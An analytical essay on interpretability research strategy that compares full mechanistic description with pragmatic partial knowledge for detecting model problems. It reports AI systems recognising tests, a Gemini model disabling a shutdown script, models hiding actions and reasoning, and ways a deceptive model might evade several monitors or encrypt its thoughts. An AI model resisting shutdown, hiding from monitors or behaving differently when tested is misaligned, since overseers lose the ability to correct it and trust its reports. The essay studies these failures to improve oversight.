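Both are right about what happened, but neither shows that internal evidence would have done better. Showing that would require a direct comparison, made before an update is released. One team could examine only the model's outputs while another also examined its activations, and each could write down which behaviours it expects users to complain about. The J-lens audits of 2026 give the second team better tools than it would have had in 2025, but most of these audits are tests by the tool's own developers, and some used models with deliberately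 introduced faults.

### When a search finds nothing

Safety questions often require a claim that a model lacks some tendency, such as a tendency to sabotage its users' code. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that without understanding a model's mechanisms, people can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and therefore struggle to rule it out. But partial knowledge of the mechanisms is much better for showing that a model has a tendency than for showing that it lacks one.

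Suppose that a tendency is present with probability $p$ before anyone looks, that a search finds it with probability $s$ if it is there, and that the search raises a false alarm with probability $f$ if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\Pr(\text{present} \mid \text{found}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f},$$

$$\Pr(\text{present} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

If $p = 10\%$, $s = 50\%$ and $f = 1\%$, a positive result raises the probability from 10% to about 85%. A negative result lowers it only to about 5%, because the search misses half of the real cases. A negative result would lower it below 0.1% only if the search found more than 99% of the real cases.

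Nobody knows $s$ for a real model. Interventions can show that a particular feature affects behaviour, which makes false alarms less likely, but experiments on the features a method has found cannot show how many it missed. Researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether the search finds it, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose during ordinary training.

The J-lens has a blind spot of this kind. The Anthropic researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked for the next word, the model answered with one ("unacceptable"), although no word for "adjective" had appeared in the lens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared in the lens at three places in the same passage. The model must have used the information both times, but the lens showed it only when the model was asked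 to name it. An auditor who relied on the lens could miss a property that was shaping the output.

Finding a concept in the lens shows that it is active, but learning what the model does with it takes a further experiment. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the lens less often than when they told models to concentrate on it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. A monitor that searched for a forbidden concept could therefore raise an alarm about a model that was following an instruction to avoid it.

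### Predicting thoughts in advance

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata's essay set off a wide debate in October 2026. That month, Yudkowsky asked for interpretability detailed enough to predict a model's thoughts. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, rejected that aim.

The 9.11 demonstration falls well short of Yudkowsky's standard, because the explanation came after the mistake. Most of the J-lens results also fall short, because they show concepts as the model processes them. In one example, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers as a model worked out $(4+17) \times 2 + 7$. A person who saw the 21 could have forecast the 42 from arithmetic alone, without understanding the model. To meet the standard, someone would have to forecast the intermediate steps when several routes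 to the answer are possible, or when the model is going to get the answer wrong.

Krishnan argues in an earlier essay, *Epicycles All The Way Down*, that there are more programs that could produce a given pattern than there are patterns, so a model may reproduce the patterns in its training text through a very different process from the one that generated the text. Krishnan thinks this is why language models can seem to understand and then fail abruptly, the way markets crash.

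If so, a model's good behaviour on familiar inputs is weak evidence of how it will behave on unfamiliar ones, which is a reason to want the detail Yudkowsky asks for. The same problem may prevent anyone from getting that detail, because many descriptions of a network's internals may also fit the same evidence, as Méloux and colleagues found in small XOR networks. And if a long piece of reasoning is computationally irreducible, no amount of detail would let anyone predict all of it much faster than by running the model.

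Less ambitious forecasts are feasible. For example, before running a new safety test, a researcher could use earlier lens readings to predict whether the concept "fake" will appear in the model's activations, and whether deleting that concept will change the model's behaviour. A colleague who had seen only the model's outputs could make the same two predictions, and the test would show whose were better.

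## Choosing between full description and useful partial knowledge

A research team can try to describe a whole model, which may take many years and may be impossible, or it can study only the parts that bear on a current problem and leave the rest unexplained. People who rely on the team's findings face a similar choice, because a finding that explains one mistake well may be far too weak to support a promise about the model's future behaviour. In late 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published opposing advice on what to aim for.

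### Gao's case for full description

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues that researchers should keep trying to understand neural networks fully, even though cruder methods produce useful results sooner. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion.

Part of Gao's argument is that mechanistic understanding should help diagnose models in the way a debugger helps a programmer find bugs. Printing a value here and there reveals only a little about a program and can mislead. A debugger shows the program's whole state, and often reveals that the programmer had made several wrong assumptions without noticing. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to be especially helpful when outside behaviour can't separate two hypotheses. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one may give the same answers in every test.

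Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply to future models. Developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell which changes to a model would defeat it, just as someone who fixes software by switching settings until it works can't predict when it will break again. A commenter on the post adds that many methods find a warning signal and then train the model until the signal disappears, which can teach the model to hide the signal instead of behaving better. Developers who understood what caused the signal could correct the cause instead. This is plausible, but nobody yet understands a large model well enough to try it.

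Gao argues that progress in such long-term research can be measured, despite a common worry that it can't, because the field has tests it is nowhere near passing. These include replacing a model's activations with values simulated from their explanations, and applying causal scrubbing to a circuit. When Gao was writing, every existing technique scored exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers used weaker ones. Progress therefore means getting the same result on a harder test. Gao admits that this creates a bad incentive, because a paper that does so looks no more impressive than the one before it.

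To show progress, Gao compares the 2022 circuit for finding the indirect object with circuits from OpenAI's weight-sparse models. The older circuit has 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels (separate numbers). The newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a slightly harder test, in which the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text, not only over sentences made for the task. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained new models to be readable, whereas the 2022 study used GPT-2 small as it was. Gao also concedes that neurons picked at random from a sparse model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

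Sparse models take too much compute to compete with the best ordinary ones, but Gao's plan doesn't require them to. Researchers would first build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. They would then look for recurring patterns in it and use them to make an interpretable GPT-2 easier to build. Outsiders could tell if the plan was failing. The case for continuing would be much weaker if years passed without an interpretable GPT-1, or if one was built but didn't speed up work on an interpretable GPT-2.

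Another commenter doubts that full understanding is a coherent goal, and considers three versions of it. If it means that a person can answer any question about the model unaided, it is unattainable, because no human can hold that much detail. If the person can look things up but must be certain of the answer, it is still unattainable, since something elsewhere in the model could overturn that answer. If a well-supported answer is enough, the goal is hard to distinguish from that of less ambitious interpretability. The commenter still wants the research to continue, partly because its results seem more likely to apply to future systems. The two sides may therefore disagree more about what the research should promise than about what to do next.

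### Google DeepMind's case for partial knowledge

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim at complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain why they stopped. Sparse autoencoders still leave a large error that shows no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Much of the behaviour that now matters is also more complex, because it comes from agents that write long chains of reasoning and use tools. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) arrives in two to five. Someone who is confident that it is much further away has less reason to follow them. They don't claim that full description is impossible, only that it is one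 bet among several and that researchers should judge it by what it lets people do.

The team now organises its work around proxy tasks, which researchers can attempt on today's models and score objectively, and where success would be evidence of progress on a problem they can't study yet. For example, if the real problem is finding hidden goals in future AI systems, a researcher can train a current model to have a secret goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to discover it. The team considers a proxy good if success would change one's mind about progress on the real problem.

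Anthropic has run this experiment, and Nanda described it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Most of the competing groups found the goal. One group that had a sparse autoencoder was so fast that its New York member finished before its West Coast members started work. By contrast, the DeepMind researchers spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, and say they couldn't tell how useful a given reduction was.

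Their main example of useful partial knowledge concerns Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing safety tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the same week, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for simple methods and against waiting for complete understanding.

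The example shows that a crude intervention can reveal a problem that ordinary testing missed. It is weaker evidence about how often the unaltered model would misbehave outside a test. Changing a model's activations can have side effects, and the DeepMind team says that ruling these out is a core difficulty. Interventions on several other directions stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests but did not make it resort to blackmail. Without a better account of what each direction does, nobody can tell which altered model behaves most like the unaltered one in real use.

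Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he used to think interpretability had a small chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thinks it has a large chance of being a medium one. He wants it to be one safeguard among several, so that it doesn't have to catch everything. He is particularly keen on probes, which take little enough compute to run on every request. A probe can recognise a harmful request even when the user has disguised it well enough to get the model's help, because the model still represents the request as harmful. When the interviewer mentioned a detection rate of 99.9%, Nanda warned that the figure would impress people more than it should. The probe detects harmful requests, not harmful intentions on the model's part, and few people had yet had the chance to try to defeat it.

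How well a portfolio works depends on whether its methods fail on the same cases. Suppose that three monitors miss 20%, 30% and 40% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all of them is

$$0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 2.4\%.$$

But if the other monitors also miss every case the best one misses, the share is 20%, no better than using the best monitor alone. A model that deliberately concealed its aims might defeat several monitors at once. One commenter on Gao's post raises the extreme case of a model that encrypts its thoughts, which would leave nothing to monitor.

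### How the pragmatic approach can go wrong

A team can do well on a proxy task without making progress on the real problem. The DeepMind researchers' example is a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test made of such cases but miss a model that deceived people more carefully. They advise researchers to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from what they care about, and to replace it when it does.

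Another danger is that competition with simpler methods determines which research survives. According to *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, researchers who study a model's internals have to do extra work and still beat methods that ignore internals. The field then keeps whatever did best on the task, whether or not anyone learned something about the model. The post concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving a score. That choice seems too stark, since a proxy task can test understanding. For example, the DeepMind team suggests finding the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from acting deceptively, which is hard to do reliably without knowing why it deceives.

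A commenter on the DeepMind post objects more broadly that important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are almost impossible to foresee. Newton couldn't have said how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it, and a rule that work must prove useful within ten years might have excluded it. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can reduce risk substantially even if they never solve the problem.

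A project supervised by Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. They could then test specific ideas, such as whether holding the model to that direction makes it harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team aims to learn within two weeks whether an idea is promising, and that limit might have ended this project. However, the team thinks Lindsey's group can reasonably explore because it is among the first to study each new model, which gives it a high chance of finding something interesting, better than that of an outside researcher with an older model.

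### Anthropic changes course

In 2025, Anthropic was the company most publicly committed to interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei likened the field's long-standing aim to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the nearer goal of making it "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean the researchers had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's.

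On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at several levels of abstraction. Anthropic gives a similar account on the team's web page, describing the mapping of internal mechanisms as the team's "early work".

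Lindsey bases this view on what newer models have done. Claude models and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so investigators need to find out why they did so. Monitoring only what a model writes may also become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

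The announcement changes Anthropic's method more than its 2025 goal of detecting most problems. That goal never required a description of the whole model, just as a doctor can find most tumours without knowing what every cell does. Amodei expected to reach it by finding far more features and circuits and automating the search, while Lindsey's team now gives priority to tools for monitoring and investigation. Explaining a known incident doesn't count towards the goal, and nobody knows how many problems the tools miss, so it is unclear whether they detect most of them.

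Lindsey's worry about written reasoning also complicates DeepMind's advice to start with the simplest method, which is often to read what the model writes. If models write down less of what they compute, researchers will more often have to look inside them, and the debugger Gao wants will become more valuable, though no easier to build.

### When AI agents write the description

AI agents could make it practical to produce a very long description. At an hour per label, one person would need about 1,650 working years to write the 3.3 million labels that Qwen3-32B's neurons require. Agents can do this work in parallel, and Cammarata already recommends using them to run the experiments that test explanations. But a person reading the labels at ten seconds each would need more than a year of nonstop reading, and would still have to learn how the neurons interact.

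A person could instead ask questions and let agents consult the description. Anthropic tried something close to this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, where AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents that could read plain-language explanations of the model's activations did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing its training data. Anthropic also used these explanations in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

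These explanations are written in English, but training doesn't directly reward the system for making them accurate. The critic of pragmatic interpretability objects that the system may invent the thoughts it reports, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which statement. The Anthropic researchers checked their main cases in other ways, such as changing the prompt and using other interpretability tools. An auditor who relied on agents for thousands of answers would have to check a sample, and could miss a convincing error like the one in GPT-5's account of the indirect-object circuit.

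Whether a description that only machines can use counts as human understanding depends on what a person can do with it. Mathematicians accept computer-checked proofs that nobody has read line by line because they trust the small program that checks them. They know the theorem is true, though they may not understand why. A test such as causal scrubbing could serve as the checker for a neural network, but it gives an average over the inputs tested, whereas a proof covers every case. A safety officer could reasonably act on a machine-readable description that had passed severe tests, but it would be misleading for them to claim to understand the model, since they couldn't predict its behaviour without asking the agents again. The officer would also need some reason besides the agents' own reports to trust them, particularly if the agents were copies of the model under investigation.

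### Three questions about one incident

The DeepMind team studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down. The model was working through a list of maths problems on a computer, and used a command to get each new problem. It received a message that the computer would shut down the next time it used the command, before it had finished the list. The model sometimes found and disabled the script that would carry out the shutdown. Models in this setting sometimes resisted even when they were instructed to allow the shutdown.

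**Why did the model do it?** To answer this debugging question, investigators need to propose a cause, change it, and see the behaviour change as predicted. They don't need to understand anything unrelated to the incident. The DeepMind researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Sometimes it put the problems first. When they added an instruction that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they stopped there without needing to examine its internals.

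Present methods can often meet this standard, although this result leaves some doubt, because a model with a weak tendency to preserve itself might also obey a clearer order. A further test could keep the shutdown but remove the unfinished problems. A model that was only confused should then stop resisting, while one with a tendency to preserve itself might continue. When a model doesn't write down the reasoning that matters, investigators will need internal evidence even to find candidate causes.

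**Will the next version of the model do it in a new kind of task?** The standard for a forecast is higher, because the explanation has to hold after further training and in untested conditions. If the confusion account is right, the new version should resist mainly when its instructions conflict with no stated priority. This forecast is useful, but it comes from reading outputs, so internal evidence would have to improve on it. Researchers have made successful predictions from internals on a small scale. Goel and colleagues, for example, predicted which features would change an answer somewhat better from the features' connections than from their usual descriptions. This falls well short of showing that internal evidence reliably improves forecasts of how a new model will misbehave, so present methods meet the standard only in narrow cases.

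**Can the developer promise that the model will never resist shutdown?** Testing can't establish this, however long it goes on. If a model resists with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of seeing no resistance in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. This stays above 5% as long as

$$p < \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{(approximately)}.$$

A model that passes a million trials could therefore still have a failure rate of nearly 3 in a million. If people gave it 100 million similar tasks a day, it could resist shutdown almost 300 times a day. This limit holds only if the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test.

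A full description could in principle do better by showing that no mechanism in the model can produce the behaviour on any input. It could be made up of separate explanations. A commenter on Gao's post asks whether every region of possible inputs might have its own explanation even if no single explanation covers them all. Together, these would be enough for a guarantee if someone proved that the regions left no gaps. With one explanation or many, the unexplained part of the model has to be too small to contain a mechanism for the behaviour, and a mechanism that responds to a rare trigger, such as a secret password, can be very small. Nanda no longer expects researchers to understand a model well enough to rule out deception this way. He doesn't think any other method can do it either, and compares asking for this to asking for a guarantee that a particular person will never betray you.

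No current method comes close to meeting this standard for a large language model. Researchers have proved lower bounds on accuracy for very small transformers, but a network with a bound of 95% could still fail on one input in twenty. A developer who needs a guarantee about shutdown would do better to base it on something simpler than the model. If the shutdown switch is on a separate machine that the model cannot reach, the guarantee depends mostly on the switch and the barrier around it, which engineers can inspect completely.
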